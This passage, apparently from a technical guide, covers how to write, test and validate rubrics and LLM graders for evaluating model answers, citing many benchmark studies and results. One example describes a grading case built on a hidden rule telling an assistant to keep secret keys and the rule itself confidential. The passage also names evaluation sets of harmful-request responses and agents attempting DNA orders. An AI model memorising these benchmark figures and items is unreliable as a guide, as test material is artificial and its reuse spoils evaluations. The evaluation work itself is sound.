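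### Testing, revising and freezing

The rubric writer should test the draft on answers not used to write it, including some from models of different strength. Two people should apply each criterion independently. If they disagree, the wording probably needs work. A criterion that every answer passes or every answer fails doesn't distinguish between these answers, though it may still matter for safety or for future models.

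*Rubricon* also compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model pass each criterion. It removes any criterion on which the stronger model's pass rate is more than 10 points below the weaker model's. For example, it would remove a criterion that the stronger model passes 60% of the time and the weaker one 80%, a gap of 20 points. A person should review the criterion before deleting it, because the stronger model may really be worse at what the criterion tests.

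Another test is to have a model write the worst answer that still gets full marks. For the subgroup rubric, this could be an answer that meets all four positive criteria but adds that there is a 3% chance the drug has no effect. That misreads the p-value, and no criterion penalizes it. *RubricArmor* (2026) calls this a missing criterion and distinguishes it from a criterion so vague that a wrong answer passes. In *Rubricon*, turning the faults of such answers into new criteria produced the largest gain of any step.

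Aich and colleagues' list of rubric failures, called RIFT, can serve as a checklist for the revision. They developed it from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. Three of its nine failures are subjective language, facts the grader has no way to verify, and bundled requirements, which the four tests already cover. The other six are:

| Failure | Example for the subgroup question |
|---|---|
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers the reason, although the question asks "why" |
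| Rigid criteria | Requires the name "Bonferroni" |
| Redundant criteria | Gives separate points for "false positives" and "chance findings" |
| Hackable criteria | Gives a point for each limitation, however irrelevant |
| Misaligned criteria | Gives points for explaining how the drug works |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives 6 points for the threshold and 1 for the explanation |

Language models are not yet reliable at finding these failures. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 rubrics in eight of the nine ways. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the damage, or its absence, 57% of the time, but recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for failures in physicians' criteria, the models agreed little on each type of failure, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30. They agreed much more on whether a response met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74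 to 0.88. The problems a model reports in a rubric are therefore suggestions for the rubric's author to consider.

After the revision, the author gives the rubric a version number and freezes its wording, points, pass mark and accepted alternatives. If a later answer reveals a fault, the author should correct it in a new version, and the evaluator should regrade every model's answers, as they would after correcting a reference answer.

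### Rubrics by experts and by models

Expert rubrics are expensive, so many developers have models write them. *RubricBench* measures how much this reduces grading accuracy. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, and a grader has to choose the answer people preferred in each pair. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question, and a senior reviewer combined the two. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The table shows accuracy when the same grader used no rubric, wrote its own, or received the human one.

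| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

The seven graders were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with generated ones, and for most of them the gap was about 27 points. More computation did not help, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell slightly when it went from 4 generated rubrics to 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy with only two randomly chosen human criteria per question, compared with 58% using its own full rubric. The automated methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote did not match any human criterion.

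The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that are hard for automated graders, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Human preferences are also an imperfect standard. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on only 71% of pairs of research reports, and a model trained to write rubrics matched their preferences 66% of the time. Still, *RubricBench* changed only the source of the rubric, so it is good evidence that choosing criteria was a major weakness of these models.

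Models are better at writing general criteria, such as that a summary should be accurate, than at specifying which facts it must contain. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, in which models write criteria for a whole type of task and then apply them. For conversation, most of the criteria that GPT-4o and four other models wrote corresponded to human ones, such as coherence or helpfulness. For summaries of biomedical papers, the match was often below 60%. The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently. But when they applied human rubrics, their scores correlated with people's scores at 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries.

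*Rubricon* (October 2026) refines rubrics automatically. It drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones, then repeatedly adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, the paper ranks eight models' answers to each task using the generated rubric and the expert one. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the selected draft before refinement and 0.39 for the best competing method. Merging all five drafts gave 0.40 but required about 103 criteria per task, while *Rubricon* used about 32.

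That is a real improvement, but at a correlation of 0.43, many answers are still ranked differently. Two experts' rubrics would not agree perfectly either, so the best possible value is below 1. On *RubricBench*, *Rubricon* reached 59.8%, only half a point above a general coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error. That figure excludes the nearly half of comparisons in which the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. *Rubricon* wrote these rubrics with GPT-5.1, so newer models may do better. Its developers still recommend that experts review every rubric.

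Experts' rubrics show why an answer lost points, but they can also miss differences in quality that an expert sees at once. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, lawyers favoured the better of two outputs in 67% of judgments when they compared them directly. When they scored outputs with a rubric, the better one scored higher only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people judged rubrics by coverage and ease of use, and they preferred those that a program had pooled from several research reports to both human-written and ordinary model-written ones.

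The most promising approach seems to be for models to propose criteria and experts to choose among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol search legal documents in five ways, for example by contract clause and by stated fact. The resulting pool of candidate criteria covered 88% of the criteria in senior lawyers' rubrics. But when a program tried to choose the best 60 candidates without seeing those rubrics, coverage fell to 35%, although 60 well-chosen candidates could have kept all 88%. New ways of searching added 6 to 10 points of coverage, while more output from the same searches added at most 1.5.

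The study tested only four tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also judged whether they matched. The selection method was crude too. It favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it probably picked near-duplicates. An expert would choose better, and choosing from a list should take less time than writing one. The expert should write down the essential criteria before reading the model's list, because a long list of plausible details can distract from a requirement the model missed.

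## Choosing and building the grader

Once a rubric is frozen, the evaluator still has to choose a grader to apply it. For the five criteria in the subgroup question's rubric, the grader could be a program written to check them, a language model asked about all five at once or one at a time, or a small model trained only to give verdicts.

| Design | Model calls per answer, with five criteria | Typical error |
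|---|---|---|
| Program that checks constraints | None | Rejects a valid answer in an unexpected form |
| Rubric compiled into code | None, once a model has written the code | Counts keywords and misses the meaning |
| One call with the whole rubric | One | Overlooks criteria or passes too many |
| One call per criterion | Five | Costs more, and may abstain often |
| Weighted tree of criteria | Up to one per lowest-level criterion | Splits or weights quality differently from experts |
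| Small decision model | One, very cheap | Misreads a criterion without giving reasons |

### Programs that check constraints

A grading program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of how well models follow instructions, uses only programs for grading. Its instructions contain constraints, such as a minimum word count, and a short function checks each one. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as precise and easy to scale but limited to a narrow set of constraints. A later benchmark, IFBench, added more types of constraint, and another, ComplexBench, used programs for some criteria and a language model for the rest.

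That mixture makes sense because language models can be poor at checking form. *RubricEval* tests graders on 3,486 verdicts, each on whether one response meets one criterion. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items and 69% of those about quantities, such as length limits. gpt-oss-120b was right on 95% and 87%, but a program that counts words should still be more reliable for checking length.

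Programs fail when a valid answer takes a form their author did not expect. For example, a program that checked the subgroup rubric's corrected-threshold criterion by searching for "0.0025" would reject an answer that used another valid correction. A program is far better suited to grading the narrow version of the question, whose answer is one false positive.

### Rubrics compiled into code

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) extends code-based grading to criteria that seem to need judgment, such as whether an argument is cogent. For each criterion, a language model writes a Python function that awards points. A program then runs the functions on every response and adds up the points, with no further model calls.

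They tested the method on pairs of responses from HealthBench, ArgQuality (written arguments) and HelpSteer (assistant replies). One response in each pair was supposed to be better, so guessing would pick it half the time.

| Grader | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B applying the written rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best compiled rubric | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

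The fastest compiled rubrics took about a hundredth of a second per evaluation, 192 times faster than Qwen3-30B.

The accuracy figures make the code look better than it is. Each figure in the middle row is for the best of nine versions, chosen on the same pairs used to measure its accuracy. The written rubric also had a weak grader. Qwen3-30B gave each criterion a yes or a no, which left some pairs tied, and a tie counts as a failure. When the smaller Qwen3-14B rated each ArgQuality criterion from 1 to 10 instead, the written rubric's accuracy rose from 65% to 90%, about the same as the best code. On HealthBench, neither the written rubric nor the compiled one was clearly more accurate than chance.

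The published code explains some of this. GPT-5.5's function for cogency gives a point for reaching 40 words and two points for stating a conclusion. It looks for a conclusion by searching for strings such as "therefore" and "so", but it ignores word boundaries, so "person" counts as a conclusion because it contains "so". Claude Sonnet 4.6's function for medical accuracy looks for contradictions but never checks whether a medical claim is true. It searches for pairs of opposites, including "should" and "should not", and "recommended" and "not recommended". Both negative phrases contain their opposites, so a reply that calls a drug "not recommended" and adds that the patient "should not" take it would register two contradictions. It would lose a point instead of gaining the three meant for a consistent reply.

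An evaluator can at least find and fix such faults by reading the code, which isn't possible with a language model's judgment. Compiled rubrics are a reasonable way to draft checks of form, but for criteria about meaning they mostly count words that tend to appear in good answers.

### One call or one per criterion

With an LLM grader, a program fills a template with the question, the response and the rubric, and sends it to the model. The model returns its verdicts in a fixed format, usually with a short explanation, and the program computes the total. The program can send the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call.

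A grader can return a separate verdict on each criterion in a single call. In one test in *Autorubric*, a grader found 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. A single overall score would have hidden this weakness, but separate verdicts would have exposed it equally well whether they came from one call or many.

Grading each criterion in a separate call also raises the cost by less than it raises the number of requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three LLM graders with separate and combined calls on 1,021 texts with about five criteria each. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, probably because a model reasons about every criterion either way. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which checked web pages against accessibility rules,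 separate calls cost $14.98, compared with $6.38 to $7.29 for batches. Separate calls found a larger share of the known problems when they returned a verdict, but they often abstained.

Pan and colleagues make the strongest case that separate calls are worth their higher cost. They compared the two methods on a sample of their benchmark, with the grader explaining its reasoning before each verdict. GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82% with separate calls and 70% with the whole checklist. Qwen2.5-32B reached 77% and 70%. Different graders also agreed more closely when they used separate calls and gave reasons. Three graders' scores for the same model then ranged from 62% to 74%, compared with 55% to 80% when they read whole checklists and gave no reasons.

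However, this benchmark was bound to disadvantage whole-checklist grading. To build it, Pan and colleagues had four models read each full checklist and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so whole-checklist verdicts on those criteria were already unstable. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, where many criteria are easy to judge.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in medicine and science. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Accuracy fell most for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small grader, which became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first half or middle of the list. The larger gpt-oss-20b changed much less. The study used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not with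 people.

The two studies also offer evidence on whether a grader should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *RubricEval*, reasoning before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points compared with giving no reasons. But Zhang, Li and colleagues got the best accuracy in five of eight settings when the grader gave its verdict before its explanation. They suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. An evaluator using a small grader should test both orders.

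### RAND's comparison of five designs

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways to build an LLM grader in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. The simplest, called single rubric, sends the task, the full scoring scale and the response in one call and gets back one overall score. The list-of-items method makes a yes-or-no call for each item the answer should contain and adds up the results.

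Criteria decomposition turns a rubric into a weighted tree. OpenAI's o4-mini split each rubric into two or three criteria and gave each of them three subcriteria. If $s_{ij}$ is the score on subcriterion $j$ of criterion $i$, the total is

$$S = \sum_i w_i \sum_j w_{ij} \, s_{ij}$$

For example, if reasoning counts for 60% and advice for 40%, an answer that earns half marks for reasoning and full marks for advice scores 0.7. An optimization program chose the weights that gave the lowest error on 85 synthetic answers.

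The last two methods change the prompt. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. DSPy, a software framework, tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error, again on synthetic answers. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write each of these answers to deserve a given score, and kept only those that o4-mini gave the same score.

Experts had already scored all four datasets. PERSUADE has school essays scored from 1 to 6, and the RAND team used 235 of them. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3. BioTAQ has 48 answers to biology questions, with up to 22 required items each, and TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6. The error measure is the average distance between the grader's score $s_i$ and the experts' score $e_i$, as a share of the scale:

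$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|s_i - e_i|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

A grader that is always one point off on TwistDNA's scale has an error of 1/6, or 17%. The table averages results over the five models used as graders.

| Dataset | Single rubric | List of items | Weighted tree | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13% | – | 16% | 13% | 26% |
| HarmBench | 12% | – | 26% | 45% | 21% |
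| BioTAQ | 17% | 15% | – | 18% | 21% |
| TwistDNA | 6% | 9% | – | 12% | 19% |

The single rubric did best or tied for best on three datasets. On BioTAQ, using a separate call for each item did slightly better on average, because it helped the three weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12% to 14%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

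The report's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That cut mainly reflects better models, because it compares the five models with older or smaller baseline graders that also used the single-rubric prompt. On HarmBench, Prometheus 1, an open model trained for grading, had an error of 35%, against 10% for GPT-4.1. On TwistDNA, the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, with 13% against 4%. The table's comparison between methods is better evidence for a simple design.

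Some of the complex methods also failed in ways that suggest a fault in one particular prompt. With DSPy, four of the five models had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The optimized prompt probably broke the grading, perhaps by leading those models to give every record the same score. Dev and colleagues think the optimization fitted the synthetic answers too closely. Prompts tuned on real answers with expert scores might have done better, but few evaluators have enough of those to set some aside for tuning.

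The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Newer models can probably keep track of a longer rubric in a single call, which would favour the simple design further, but the report can't show this.

The RAND team also compared GPT-4.1 with a few non-experts. On the essays, its error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology questions, the difference between its error and that of three research assistants was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

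### Grading exams with and without the official answer

If a single prompt is enough, the next question is how capable the grader has to be. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published exam papers once and extracted each question with its official answer and scoring criteria, where these existed. Cheaper models then graded the answers.

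Six configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) both answered the questions and graded the answers. Lin added an empty answer sheet, which should score zero, and a reference sheet containing the official answers, which should get nearly full marks. Each of the six graders scored all eight sheets three times, for 24 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 verdicts.

These anchor sheets guard against graders that agree with one another but are all wrong, for example because they give every answer 85%. The empty sheet got zero all 432 times. The reference sheet averaged 99%, excluding eight questions with no official answer. But the anchors only test the two ends of the scale, and half-right answers are harder to grade. An evaluator can add anchors in the middle, such as answers A and B for the subgroup rubric, which have known scores of 8 and −4.

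The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader model explained 0.2%. The other 4.3% came from differences between graders on particular answers. More reasoning effort in answering raised Luna's score from 79% to 93%, but more effort in grading changed scores by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 cost much more than the cheaper graders but gave nearly the same scores.

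The 0.2% means no grader was much harsher or more lenient than the others overall, though they could all still be wrong. The 95.6% also includes differences between questions, since answers to easy questions tend to score higher whoever wrote them. This makes the graders' share look smaller.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the same graders score the same answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. One version removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. The other removed the official answer as well.

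| What the grader sees | Reliability (ICC) | Change in average score | Median spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points | 68% |

The last column covers the five questions on which the answers clearly differed in quality. Without the official answer, graders could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, probably because they could work out the solution themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because graders again had to answer the question themselves. Chandak and colleagues likewise found that a reference answer improves grading more than a larger model does.

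Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because no version kept the criteria and removed only the official answer. Criteria that state the necessary facts, as verifiable criteria should, might have worked just as well. Also, three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer.

The study is small, and all its questions come from one country's exams, in Traditional Chinese. It used no human graders, so it measures whether models agree with one another, not with examiners. On the essays, the six writers' scores were within four percentage points of each other regardless of how much guidance the graders had, so either the essays were about equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

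### Why the studies disagree about splitting

Pan and colleagues found that separate checks improve grading. The RAND team found that splitting a rubric made grading worse, and Lin found that detailed criteria did not measurably improve it. The studies split different things and compared their results with different standards.

| Study | What changed | Standard of comparison | Effect of splitting |
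|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | One call per criterion | Labels that models agreed on, with a sample checked by people | 7 to 12 points more accurate |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | One call per criterion | Majority vote of three models | More accurate in 7 of 8 settings |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | One call per criterion | Human labels | Little change in most of 27 comparisons |
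| Dev and colleagues, biology answers | One call per item on an expert's list | Expert scores | Better for three of five models |
| Dev and colleagues, essays and HarmBench | New subcriteria written by a model | Expert scores | Worse for all five models |
| Lin | Criteria added to an official answer | Agreement between graders | No measurable change |

The rubric matters most. Experts gave each PERSUADE essay one score for overall quality, so a model that divides this judgment into six parts has to guess what the experts valued and how much, and every wrong guess adds error. This fits Livingston's advice to use analytic scoring only when the question writer can list the features that matter. Separate calls sometimes helped on BioTAQ, whose experts had written such a list. The features of good serial drama are also hard to list, and *DramaGrow* (2026), which tested graders for it, found that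 a structured rubric did no better than a flat one (54% against 56% agreement with a human panel).

A grader's measured accuracy also depends on whether errors are counted on each criterion or in the total score. Pan and colleagues counted errors on single criteria, and some of these cancel out in the total. For example, a grader that wrongly passes one two-point criterion and wrongly fails another still gives the right total.

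*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the most useful comparison for an evaluator with a finished rubric, because it used human labels and changed only whether the grader applied the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Of 27 comparisons, 16 showed that the two methods' accuracy was within five points, seven were inconclusive, and four found significant differences. Whole-rubric calls were about six points better for two graders on essays by learners of English, but about five points worse for one grader on answers to everyday questions and for another on assistant replies. With a capable model and a rubric of about five criteria, separate calls therefore seem to make little difference on average. They are more likely to help with a small grader or a long rubric.

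### Small decision models

A decision model is a cheaper substitute for an LLM grader. It receives the question, the response, all the criteria and the permitted answers for each criterion in one request. For each criterion, it returns a probability for every permitted answer, such as 0.83 for "met" and 0.15 for "unmet", and writes no text. A program then takes the most likely answer as the verdict on that criterion.

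*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's open model Decider. It compared them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 verdicts from nine sets of texts that people had labelled. Jev graded everything in 29 seconds for six cents. The LLM graders, with one call per criterion, cost between $1.84 and $20.59 and took at least 14 minutes.

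Jev was significantly more accurate than an LLM grader in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5. The table shows five of the nine sets. Its last column shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others, where that figure is available.

| Texts | Jev | Decider | Best LLM grader | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (met or unmet) | 81% | 80% | 79% | – |
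| HealthBench replies (met or unmet) | 77% | 75% | 80% | – |
| Essays by learners of English | 13% | 47% | 30% | 51% |
| Assistant replies | 49% | 63% | 55% | – |
| Whole conversations | 49% | 41% | 57% | 65% |

Yes-or-no criteria gave much better results than scales with several levels, which is another reason to write yes-or-no criteria where possible. On the essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the LLM graders put at most 4% there. On the assistant replies, giving the same level every time would have been right 60% of the time. Only Decider did better, and its training data included labels from the same dataset.

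Because the decision model is cheap, it could grade every answer first and pass only its uncertain verdicts to an LLM grader, in what is called a cascade. With Jev as the first grader, a cascade could match the best LLM grader for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. But even with the cut-off for uncertainty chosen in hindsight, the best such cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate, at most, than the best single grader.

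The gain was small because the graders made the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM graders gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider the figures were 87% and 48%. The median verdict of three LLM graders was never significantly better than the verdict of the best single grader.

These shared errors also weaken Lin's evidence. On all seven sets with graded scales, the automated graders agreed more with one another than with people. Lin's graders could all have misread half-right answers in the same way, and neither their agreement nor the anchor sheets would have revealed it. This is less likely because they had an official answer, and comparing an answer with an official one leaves less room for interpretation than rating its coherence.

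### An order of choice

An evaluator should first look for criteria that code can check, such as length, required format, a numerical answer or whether a program runs. If valid answers can take several forms, the code has to accept all of them, or a language model should grade the criterion instead.

For everything else, the grader should see a reference answer if one exists. If the question has no official answer, an expert can write a reference, and the evaluator should state in the prompt that other sound answers also earn credit. For the subgroup question, the reference could be answer A with a corrected threshold added. A good reference may also let the evaluator use a cheaper grader. Without a good reference, the grader's ability matters more, and a stronger model is worth its price.

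The first version of the grader should be a single call that includes the complete rubric and returns a verdict and a short reason for each criterion. This costs little, and the separate verdicts show which criteria cause problems. If experts judge the work as a whole and can't list what they value, the grader should give one overall score on their scale, because using a tree of subcriteria generated by a model will probably make its scores agree less with theirs.

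The evaluator can then try the anchor sheets and a set of answers that people have graded. If the grader misses particular criteria, the evaluator can next grade those criteria in separate calls, which takes fewer calls than splitting the whole rubric. A decision model is worth testing when the volume is large and the criteria are yes-or-no. A second grader is worth adding only if it is right where the first one is wrong. The evaluator should keep any of these changes only if it brings the scores closer to people's scores on answers that weren't used to choose the change. The improvement should also be larger than the variation in scores between two runs of the same grader.

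## Checking the grader and correcting the score

Even if the grader is simple, the evaluator has to compare its grades with human labels on a sample of answers to find out how often it is wrong and whether it is too lenient or too strict. The comparison shows which criteria the grader misjudges, and the evaluator can use it to correct a model's score for the grader's mistakes.

### The validation procedure

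The evaluator first collects good, middling and bad answers from several models, weak and strong. A grader tested only on obviously right and obviously wrong answers will look more accurate than it is.

At least two people then label every answer, one criterion at a time, using the frozen rubric. They don't see each other's labels, the grader's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote the answer. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether models recommend items that are really in a catalogue, the labelling form, by contrast, displayed the LLM grader's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this drew people's labels towards the verdict, so the agreement they measured is probably too high.

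Next, the evaluator measures the two labellers' agreement with a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, and rewords any criterion they often disagree on before attributing errors to the grader. The labellers settle their remaining disagreements by rechecking the answer, and the evaluator compares the grader's results with the settled labels. The comparison should report sensitivity and specificity for each type of criterion, because a single overall figure can hide that a grader checks format well but reasoning badly. Reading the grader's mistakes also helps, because a misunderstood instruction is much easier to fix than an inability to follow the argument.

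The evaluator should repeat the comparison after any change to the grader, including a new prompt, a new model version or a different number of criteria per call. The old labels remain valid if the rubric hasn't changed, so only the grader has to run again. When the evaluator tests a new model, its answers may contain mistakes that the earlier comparison didn't cover, so people need to label some of those answers too.

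### RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues followed most of this procedure to build RuVerBench, which they describe in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). It contains 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, each on whether one piece of a model's work meets one criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 concern records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens and include every command the agent ran and its output.

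The researchers removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They gave nine professional annotation teams a trial task and hired the most accurate one for each domain. The written rules did not count an agent's plan to act as an action, and they passed a criterion only if there was positive evidence that it was met. A separate internal group labelled everything again and agreed with the first labels on 90.4% of criteria (kappa 0.81). The researchers rechecked every disagreement. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500 at US rates.

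They then tested 18 models as graders. The scores below are balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of criteria in each domain.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labellers, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best graders look about as good as people, but the human scores should be read with caution because they compare each group's original labels with final labels that came from the same two groups. The researchers rechecked only disagreements, so any mistake that both groups made stayed in the final labels, and a grader that got it right lost credit. The coding scores are also imprecise because only 145 of the 843 criteria failed. With a specificity of about 85%, that alone gives a margin of error of roughly three points, so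 the one-point gap between GPT-5.4 and people could be due to chance.

Results by type of criterion are more useful for choosing a grader. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format but 86.4 on logic. On coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tool use. Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' errors and found two main kinds. Sometimes the models accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and sometimes they added requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, a hidden instruction told an assistant not to reveal secret keys or mention the rule itself. The assistant refused to paste a key but explained that a rule forbade it. The criterion required the assistant to keep the rule hidden, but the grader passed the answer because the key stayed secret.

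GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records and too lenient on research reports. A general instruction to be stricter would therefore improve its grading of research reports but worsen its grading of coding records.

The team tested such instructions with six models on a fifth of the data. On coding records, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is weak. Kimi was the strongest of the six, yet its score changed more than gpt-oss-120b's. A fifth of the data also contains only about 29 failed coding criteria, so one changed verdict among them moves the score by almost two points. The experiment does show that an evaluator can't assume a prompt that helped one grader will help another.

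Grading several criteria in one call made little difference on research reports. On coding records, every model lost accuracy, often by more than ten points, once a call contained four or five criteria. Comparisons on shorter texts mostly found little difference with capable graders, so the length of the evidence probably matters more than the number of criteria. An evaluator who grades long agent records should use a separate call for each criterion.

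Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same model also helped, more on coding than on reports, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes only remove random variation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that seven open models' repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every setting tested, so ten votes from one model are much less informative than ten independent votes.

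### Whose labels count as correct

Human labels are expensive, so Pan and colleagues used models to produce most of the labels in RubricEval. They first had two people label 506 verdicts on which LLM graders had disagreed. When four models agreed on a verdict, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time, but when they split, the majority matched it only 69.5% of the time. For the split cases, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons, and kept a label only if both reached the same verdict. That raised the match to 85.4%.

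The four models settled the labels in the easy part of the final benchmark, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 settled those in the hard part. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy part but 56% on the hard part, which is close to guessing. o3 scored highest on the hard part, at 85%, but it had helped to write the labels. Two people checked 160 of the final labels and agreed with 85% of them (kappa 0.70). A grader that always agreed with those people would match only about 85% of the labels, so RubricEval can identify a weak grader but can't reliably rank the best ones.

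*Rubricon* tested its grader on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs that experts had already judged, taken from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. With *Rubricon*'s prompt, four models agreed with the experts at a kappa between 0.56 and 0.58, and the cheapest, GPT-5 mini, did as well as the others. Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini repeated its own verdict on 97.2% of criteria, so a grader can be very consistent and still disagree with experts fairly often.

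The developers, who are not experts in these professions, also labelled 367 of the criteria. On these criteria, they agreed with the experts less than GPT-5 mini did (a kappa of 0.28 versus 0.46). If they had used their own labels to validate the grader, they would have counted many of its correct verdicts as mistakes. For specialist work, a few expert labels are more useful than many from non-experts.

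How well a grader agrees with humans can depend heavily on which humans are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The crowdworkers seem to have valued something different, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the grader's scores did. An evaluator who reports that a grader "agrees with humans" should therefore say which humans. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that human judgments may themselves fail to measure the intended quality, in which case agreement with them is weak evidence that the grader measures it.

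### How errors add up

If a grader judges 92% of individual criteria correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all ten criteria of a rubric correctly is $0.92^{10}$, or 43%. When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, this grader would fail a perfect answer more than half the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster on difficult answers, so the grader would judge all ten criteria correctly for more than 43% of answers but average more errors on the rest.

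Grader errors affect total scores less, but they still multiply the differences between answers by Youden's J, on average. If the grader is right 92% of the time on both met and unmet criteria, J is 0.84, and a true gap of 4 points becomes 3.4 on average. Testing on more questions makes average scores more precise but does not restore the missing 0.6 points.

### The corrected pass rate

If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove the bias. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers and $p$ the share that the grader passes. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, Collot and colleagues' formula for the measured share becomes

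$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,\theta$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

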